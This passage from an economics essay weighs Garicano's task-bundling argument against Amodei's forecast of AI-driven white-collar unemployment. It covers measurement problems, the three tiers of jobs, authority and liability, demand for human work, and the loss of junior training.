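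The surveys don't record how long each task takes, so Bouquet and Sheffi assume that doing any task in an occupation once takes the same amount of time. A five-minute task that someone does every working day therefore counts 260 times as much as a month-long audit that she does once a year, although the audit takes about seven times as many hours over the year. Bouquet and Sheffi also tested other assumptions about duration, but data on actual durations would help.

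Even perfect data on working time wouldn't measure bundle strength. A bank relationship manager could spend half her time reading accounts and half meeting clients whether her bundle is weak or strong. Its strength depends on how much worse the meetings go if somebody else reads the accounts.

In *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026) compared the tasks of 302 US occupations in 1977 and 2018. They call an occupation unique if few others share its tasks. Wages grew faster in occupations that became more unique, and more slowly in those that lost distinctive tasks or gained tasks that were already common elsewhere.

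That finding supports Garicano's argument about competition: a worker whose remaining tasks are common in other occupations has more potential competitors, which lowers her pay. Like most of this evidence, it is a correlation, and it comes from a period before language models. Uniqueness is less convincing as a measure of unbundling cost. Filing travel expenses appears in many jobs precisely because it is hard to hand over, so a common task isn't necessarily easy to separate, even if it doesn't depend on any particular other task.

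Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), discussing the French data, reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations and argues that the more a job can be done from home, the easier it is to automate. This is somewhat plausible, because remote colleagues already have to put what they know into files and messages, which an AI could also read. But in the American payroll data, accounting for remote work reduces the gap for young workers only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Also, being able to do a whole job from home doesn't mean that its tasks can be separated from one another.

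The most promising measure is probably how often tasks appear together in job advertisements. Suppose that, out of 1,000 advertisements, 200 mention reconciling accounts and 100 mention advising clients. If employers combined tasks at random, about 20 advertisements would mention both. If 80 do, the two tasks appear together four times as often as they would by chance, which suggests that employers have some reason not to split them.

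That reason may have nothing to do with unbundling costs. A small company might ask one person to run the payroll and order the office supplies because neither task fills a working week. The tasks are easy to separate, but hiring two people would make no sense. Giving one task to AI could make sense, because AI can work for as little as five minutes a month. A measure based on all advertisements would therefore overestimate how well this job is protected.

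Large employers are more informative because they have enough work to fill separate jobs. If a company with 5,000 employees still gives two tasks to the same person, splitting them is probably expensive. Chen and colleagues know the size of most employers in their data, and 21.6% of the advertisements come from those with more than 1,000 employees. They also have 30 million advertisements from 2022, most of which employers must have posted before ChatGPT was released that November.

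The measure should apply to particular jobs, because one job title can cover very different bundles. In the Chinese data, basic bookkeeping makes up 68% of the tasks in the lowest-paid accounting jobs and 49% in the highest-paid, where compliance and data analysis make up more of the work. A single estimate for all accountants would be misleading. A single estimate would work much better for Java developers, whose tasks are nearly the same at every level of experience.

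With such a measure, researchers could re-examine the flat average that Chen and colleagues found. They could compare tasks that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how often large employers combined them with the rest of the job in 2022. The theory predicts that the tasks combined less often have since disappeared from advertisements for the same kind of job, while those combined more often have stayed. If both have stayed, employers either haven't started to split weak bundles or are cutting whole jobs instead.

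## Does bundling rule out mass unemployment?

Bundling alone doesn't rule out mass unemployment. Garicano, Li and Wu model one occupation at a time, and in their model an occupation loses jobs when its bundle is weak and demand is inelastic enough. Unemployment also depends on whether the people who lose those jobs find others, which a model of a single occupation can't predict.

Garicano nevertheless predicts in his essay that AI won't cause mass unemployment in rich economies that can pay for the transition. Petrilli (2026) writes in his review, *AI, Messy Jobs, and the Future of Schooling*, that the book similarly predicts neither a life of leisure nor a world where nobody can get a job.

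The forecast relies on five claims that go beyond the model:

1. Most people work in strong bundles.
2. Those bundles stay strong as AI improves.
3. AI won't do the whole job at once.
4. Organisations need people to hold authority and bear the consequences of decisions.
5. Spending will move to work in which humans still add value.

Whether people spend enough on new kinds of human work matters more than how many old bundles break. Enough of this spending would prevent mass unemployment even if many old bundles broke. If people spent too little, strong bundles might not keep enough of them employed.

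Garicano told Mounk that he doesn't expect "widespread, long-term unemployment", but he conceded that the transition could be hard. He compared it to the Engels' Pause during the Industrial Revolution, when British workers' wages stagnated or fell for about 50 years (roughly 1790 to 1840), which is longer than most careers.

A country that can pay for the transition may still handle it badly. At a press event described in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, suggested modelling help for displaced workers on the American aid programme for people who lost their jobs after the NAFTA trade agreement. He then admitted that the programme hadn't worked because the benefits were too hard to get.

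### Amodei's forecast

In May 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Those job losses alone wouldn't necessarily raise unemployment that far. If a tenth of all jobs were entry-level white-collar ones, losing half of them would add about five percentage points to unemployment, even if nobody found other work, taking the American rate from about 4% to 9%. For unemployment to reach 20%, AI would also have to displace many experienced or manual workers.

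Amodei makes his strongest case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He accepts that machines usually help workers at first. Better ploughs made farmers more productive, and when threshing machines later took over part of the work, farmers did more of the rest. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did nearly everything, and by then people could move to factories.

He would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course, for four reasons. AI is improving faster than people can change jobs. It also has so many mental abilities that someone who loses a job in finance may find AI already at work in consulting, law and whatever new jobs appear. It is progressing from the level of weaker workers to that of stronger ones, so retraining may not help people with lower intellectual ability. Finally, its weaknesses don't last, because developers collect the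 tasks a model fails at and train the next model on them.

The most direct challenge to Garicano's argument is that if the human part of a job is whatever AI can't do yet, developers will be working to close that gap.

Amodei sounded more hopeful at the event with Dimon in May 2026, where he said that if AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote of a "decent possibility" that AI causes significant and enduring job loss whatever anyone does. The two statements are compatible if this expansion is temporary, as it was in farming.

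When AI does 90% of a job, sales have to rise to ten times their original level to keep everyone employed. If the AI costs enough that the price falls by only 70%, this requires a price elasticity of demand of about 1.9. When AI does 99% of the job, sales have to reach 100 times their original level. If it does the whole job, higher sales can't keep anyone employed in it.

Anthropic, Amodei's company, has modelled what it would take to produce unemployment on this scale. Its *What will our economic future look like?* (September 2026) treats jobs as bundles of tasks and sets out three scenarios for the United States in 2030.

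| Scenario | What AI does | Extra GDP | Workers' share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Has about the same effect as the internet | 1.6% | 59.4% |
| Substantial | Can do half of all knowledge work, though people still do most of it without AI | 8.3% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | Does nearly all knowledge work by itself and creates almost no new knowledge tasks for people | 32.4% | 45.2% |

Unemployment stays within its historical range in the modest and substantial scenarios. In the extreme scenario, it reaches 11.9%, near the bottom of Amodei's range. Some of the economists who reviewed the model considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model also leaves out highly capable robots, which could take some of the manual jobs that displaced knowledge workers move into.

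So far there is little sign of such losses. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* that US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment hadn't risen more among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate than among other workers. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. This is only weak evidence against Amodei, whose five-year forecast runs until May 2030 and who agreed in January that AI probably wasn't displacing workers yet.

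### The three tiers of jobs

*Messy Jobs* sorts work into three tiers. The examples in the table come from Coy, and the shares come from the Markus' Academy summary of Garicano's July talk.

| Tier | Kind of work | Examples | Share of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single clean task whose result is easy to check | Writing a function in a well-specified program, drafting a routine contract clause | A few percent |
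| 2 | A strong bundle of mental, social and physical tasks | Nurse, store manager, factory manager | Most careers |
| 3 | Work that rests on authority, trust and relationships | Entrepreneur, senior manager | At least 10% |

Garicano expects AI to take over tier 1 work quickly and its price to collapse, unless demand, regulation or a preference for human work protects it. In tier 2, AI assists people. In tier 3, people make decisions that others have to accept, or rebuild an organisation around a new technology.

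If these shares are right, AI threatens few jobs outright. But they are judgements rather than measurements, and the tier given a few percent looks too small. Garicano's example of the cleanest job is truck driving, and Mounk says about 5% of working men worldwide drive for a living. It also isn't clear whether the few percent refers to today's jobs or to those left after AI has taken over the clean ones. A small share wouldn't be reassuring if most of the tier had already disappeared.

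Jobs with several easily separated tasks, like the bookkeeping clerk's, don't fit neatly into any of the tiers. Petrilli puts bundles of routine tasks with the jobs that AI can automate. That seems sensible, but bookkeeping clerks alone make up about 1% of American workers, and a few occupations that size would make tier 1 much larger.

Owens says the book's test is whether the rest of a job still works when one task is removed. Applying it takes some knowledge of the job. Monge, who sorted government jobs this way, calls the result his own exploratory judgement. Of the jobs he looked at, teaching had the largest share of the working day exposed to generative AI, 49%, but he considers it well beyond what AI can do alone because teachers' tasks depend so much on their relationships with pupils. Many people would agree with him about teachers, but they might not agree about insurance adjusters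 or marketing managers, and the forecast depends on thousands of occupations like these.

### Whether strong bundles stay strong

A bundle can weaken even if the work itself doesn't change. For example, autonomous AI can become cheap enough to make a costly split worthwhile. AI may also lower the cost of the split, as Garicano warned in July. It can listen to a client meeting, read every earlier message and brief the next person in seconds.

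Garicano's main reply is that some knowledge is never recorded. A building contractor knows which electrician played tricks on her last time and how to get him to arrive on time. Employees also know things that give them power, such as who refuses to work with whom, and they have good reason not to tell a machine. Serôdio mentions research in which workers hid more of what they knew after learning that their data would train AI.

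Some jobs clearly depend on such secrets, but others depend on them much less. Much of what a bank's relationship manager knows about her clients is in emails, loan files and account histories that already belong to the bank. The bank could also start recording her meetings. It can do without some of her knowledge if splitting the job saves more than that knowledge is worth.

The engineering head at a manufacturing plant fits Garicano's argument better. In his career advice on Marginal Revolution, he argues that AI makes the knowledge in textbooks and code cheap, but much of the value of her job comes from local knowledge. She knows which foreman will resist a new layout and what he would accept in exchange. Nobody has written this down, and some of it changes every week.

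The claim that strong bundles stay strong is plausible for some jobs and doubtful for many others. The cost of unbundling a job depends partly on how much of the work is recorded in writing, and employers can record more of it.

### AI that does the whole job

The unbundling cost protects a worker only while AI does part of her job. Garicano describes AI doing an entire project. He had spent six months on a study of climate debates in the European Parliament, collecting 46,000 speeches and writing software to classify and analyse them. He then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to do the same for debates about AI. Six to ten hours later he had the complete analysis, with every table and figure.

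The project combined data collection, programming and statistics, and mistakes in one would have spoiled the others. A research assistant might well have called it a strong bundle, but nobody had to separate the tasks because one AI system did them all. Garicano chose the question and the AI had his earlier programs to work from, so the work was easier than starting from nothing, but a research assistant hired to repeat the study would have had the same help.

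A strong bundle can even make a worker easier to replace. In the earlier bank example, a loan costs $33 if the manager's bundle is strong and $26 if it is weak. Suppose an AI can handle the entire loan for $30, including the cost of its mistakes. The bank with the strong bundle saves $3 per loan by replacing its manager. The bank with the weak bundle keeps a person for the meeting, because that is $4 cheaper than having the AI handle the entire loan.

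In practice, some of the things that make a bundle strong can also make the whole job hard for AI. If the meeting regularly produces surprises that the AI can't handle, its mistakes will do more damage and the manager's job will be safer. Spillovers between tasks don't protect the job in the same way. A person who hasn't read the accounts does worse in the meeting, but an AI that has read them can use them there without anyone having to pass the information on.

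Many jobs also include tasks that AI can't do. Anthropic cites the example of a nurse bathing a patient, and McCrory says there is no occupation in the US government's database for which Claude handles every task. Such tasks protect nurses better than people who work entirely at a computer, since some of the remaining tasks in office jobs, such as attending internal meetings, exist only because people do the rest of the work.

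A further defence is comparative advantage. Serôdio argues that even if AI were better and cheaper at everything, computing power would be limited, so firms would use it where AI's lead was greatest and hire people for the rest. Amodei replies that this argument fails if AI is thousands of times more productive, because people's wages could be very low and even tiny transaction costs could make it pointless to trade with them.

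An invented example shows what they disagree about. Suppose a computer system can earn $900 an hour designing drugs, and a person needs an hour to write a report. If the system could write the report in a minute, that minute would be worth $15, so a firm would pay a person up to $15 for the report. If the system needed only a second, the firm would pay at most 25 cents. Comparative advantage would still leave people something to do, but most would presumably turn down 25 cents an hour.

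### Authority, trust and liability

Garicano separately argues that firms will need people even if AI can do most of their tasks. He sees a firm as a coalition of people who want different things. Marketing wants more advertising, the engineers want more computing power, and the lawyers want more checks. There isn't enough money for all of it, so somebody has to decide which requests to turn down.

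He draws on several economists to explain why this is hard to automate. Kenneth Arrow argued that people who hold information have reasons to distort it, and that trust, which nobody can simply buy, restrains them. Oliver Williamson showed how one side of a deal can exploit the other once the other has invested. For example, the AI company xAI could have built its Colossus data centre anywhere, but once it had spent billions in Memphis, the city could and did demand concessions. In such dealings, a human manager has a reputation to lose with people she will meet again, and her firm can dismiss her if she fails.

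Oliver Hart and John Moore studied decisions that no contract covers. A building contract may set a March deadline but not specify who goes first when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day, so somebody must have the right to decide. Garicano adds that people accept a decision against them more easily if the process looked fair and the person who decided is accountable for the result. He thinks this is why organisations hold so many meetings.

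He concedes that AI could in principle acquire this kind of standing. But company registers, professional licences and courts that can compel testimony took centuries to develop, and he sees no equivalents for AI.

AI may not need legal standing of its own, though. In Utah, a company's malpractice insurance covers the AI that renews prescriptions, and the state arranged this without treating the AI as a person. If injured customers can sue a firm for what its AI decides, they have someone to hold responsible, even if no employee made the decision.

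The authority argument also shows only that firms need somebody, not how many people they need. One manager could answer for a hundred AI systems. She would also have fewer conflicts to settle, since many of those Garicano describes exist only because departments consist of people. AI systems with different goals might also compete for the advertising budget, but the manager could end the dispute by changing their instructions, without having to persuade the losing side.

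Competition could reduce the number further. Paul Cheek, whose book is the subject of MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, argues that companies fall behind when they keep people involved in decisions that AI can make more efficiently. His argument is convincing for setting prices or ordering stock, but less so for a dispute with the city of Memphis, where the other side cares who it is dealing with.

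Garicano's argument is therefore strongest for dealings with outsiders and for organisations that still employ many people. It can't support the whole forecast, because even if authority and relationships kept 15% of people in work, the other 85% would need another reason to have jobs.

### New firms and fewer people per job

An established bank incurs the unbundling cost if it splits its managers' jobs, but a new lender has no such jobs to split and can design its service around what AI does well.

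Suppose the bank has 100 small-business clients, and 60 of them have simple finances that show up fully in their card payments. A new lender offers these 60 a cheaper loan that needs no meeting. The bank keeps only the 40 complicated clients, who still want a manager familiar with both their accounts and their plans. The manager's bundle is as strong as before, but the bank needs 60% less of her time. A study that looked only at how the bank divided its work would find no change.

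Amodei expects something like this across the economy. If large companies adopt AI slowly, he thinks startups with far fewer employees may replace them. He says teams of a few people are already building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Mounk notes that new companies often had to push out old ones before the internet raised productivity. Garicano himself foresees one-person companies, in which a single expert directs many AIs. Owens reports from the working paper that productivity rises most when jobs are split up, which would favor firms that start with jobs already split.

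Serôdio replies that firms employ people for reasons that cheaper AI doesn't remove. Nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, and firms and workers don't know everything about each other. Replacing all wage labour would mean rebuilding the institutions that deal with these problems, and such changes have been slow in the past. Factories took half a century to displace cottage weaving, and electricity took forty years to noticeably raise productivity because factories had to be redesigned around it.

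Amodei answers that slow adoption only delays job losses. The length of the delay probably differs between industries. A new bank needs a licence, capital and depositors who trust it, whereas a new marketing agency needs little more than clients.

Jobs can also disappear without new firms or broken bundles. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 80 have jobs that are strong bundles. AI lets each of the 80 produce 50% more, but customers buy only 20% more of their output, so firms need only 64 of them. Every occupation still exists and every remaining worker still does the whole job, but 16 people are out of work. Unless they find other work, unemployment is well within Amodei's range.

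Strong bundles don't prevent mass unemployment, because the number of jobs also depends on what customers buy. Amodei said at the event with Dimon that companies can do the same work with fewer resources or more with the same resources, and that doing more takes creativity. Companies that do more also need customers to buy the extra output.

### What people will pay a human to do

Garicano wrote his essay partly to answer one by Alex Imas, who starts with those buyers. As farming became more productive, Americans spent a smaller share of their income on food, and agriculture's share of the workforce fell from 40% in 1900 to under 2% today. Imas expects AI to make many other things cheap in the same way, and people to spend the savings on things where a human is part of what they are buying. He calls this the relational sector, which includes nurses, teachers and therapists, but also personal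 chefs, tailors, craft brewers and live performers.

Part of his evidence is about exclusive goods. Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people pay extra for something others can't have, and in the experiment with Graelin Mandel this premium halved when a machine had made the good. If a print is worth $30 to a buyer and being the only owner is worth another $10, she would pay $40 for one by a human artist and $35 for one by a machine. She would pay only $5 more for the artist's print, so he can compete only if it costs less than $5 more to make than the machine's.

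This is better evidence for a market in handmade luxuries than for jobs for most of the workforce. People pay the premium because others can't have the good, so the premium should shrink if millions of former office workers start making exclusive things. Nursing and teaching could employ far more people, but people may care more about the result of those services than about who provides them. Garicano isn't sure he would want a person rather than a robot to look after him in old age. Amodei reports that his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, found Claude's bedside manner better than that of her care providers.

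Garicano accepts part of Imas's argument but expects most of the surviving work to be in strong bundles and in running organisations. He describes Imas's economy as what customers want and his own as what organisations need, and says the second is larger. But organisations need managers only while they have something to sell, so his forecast depends on customers as much as Imas's does.

In his interview with Mounk, Garicano adds other sources of demand for workers: services that AI hardly affects, such as hairdressing, industries like health care where lower prices bring in many more customers, and new occupations that nobody can foresee. Mounk objects that this assumes nobody will build a good household robot in the next 20 or 30 years. Garicano answers that competition would make robots cheap, so consumers would gain and people might work fewer hours. He also argues that an economy can't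 work without humans, because nothing has value if nobody can afford to buy it.

That last argument shows that an economy needs buyers, but they could be shareholders. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the workers' share of GDP falls from about 60% to 45%, and knowledge workers' wages fall by more than 10%. Other workers gain, so total income from work barely changes. Output keeps growing and people still buy it, even though many knowledge workers have no job.

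The speed of the shift may matter more than where the money goes. Agriculture's share of American employment fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year on average. If entry-level white-collar jobs are a tenth of all jobs and half of them disappear within five years, the loss is one percentage point a year, about three times as fast. The economy might eventually create enough work for everyone, as it did after farm employment declined, and still go through a decade of high unemployment.

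### Junior workers

Garicano accepts that AI is disrupting career ladders. Coy explains that junior employees have traditionally done dull work for low pay and received training in return. AI is very good at the dull work, so juniors have less to offer in exchange for training.

Suppose a trainee lawyer does routine work worth $70,000 a year to her firm. The firm pays her $50,000 and spends $20,000 of senior lawyers' time training her, so it breaks even. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, the firm loses $65,000 a year by employing her. Even if she worked for nothing, it would lose $15,000. Garicano expects universities to take over training that used to happen on the job. Otherwise, he says, graduates may end up paying for internships.

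The firm will eventually need new senior lawyers, but it has little reason to train them, because a competitor can hire them as soon as they are useful. If a profession starts with 100 seniors, and each year four retire and only one trainee becomes a senior, 70 are left after ten years. Their bundles may be just as strong as before, and their pay may rise because there are fewer of them. In Gans's model, too, bundling can keep the senior job and eliminate the junior one.

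This problem may be worst in strong bundles. A trainee can learn to reconcile accounts from a textbook, but learns to connect the accounts with what a client says by reconciling accounts and talking with clients many times. Universities could probably teach the first skill better than the second.

Higher pay for seniors would eventually give firms a reason to train people again, perhaps under contracts that make trainees stay or repay the cost. AI might also shorten apprenticeships in some professions. Garicano expects it to let less-trained workers do harder work. Nurse practitioners, for example, could handle cases that used to require a doctor, though somebody would still have to notice when the AI is wrong.

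The damage to career ladders could be large even without mass layoffs. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects American companies to hire few people and fire few for another year. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are available for work and looking for it, or waiting to return to a job. A graduate who stops looking and goes back to university isn't counted, so unemployment could stay near 4% even if law firms stopped training lawyers.
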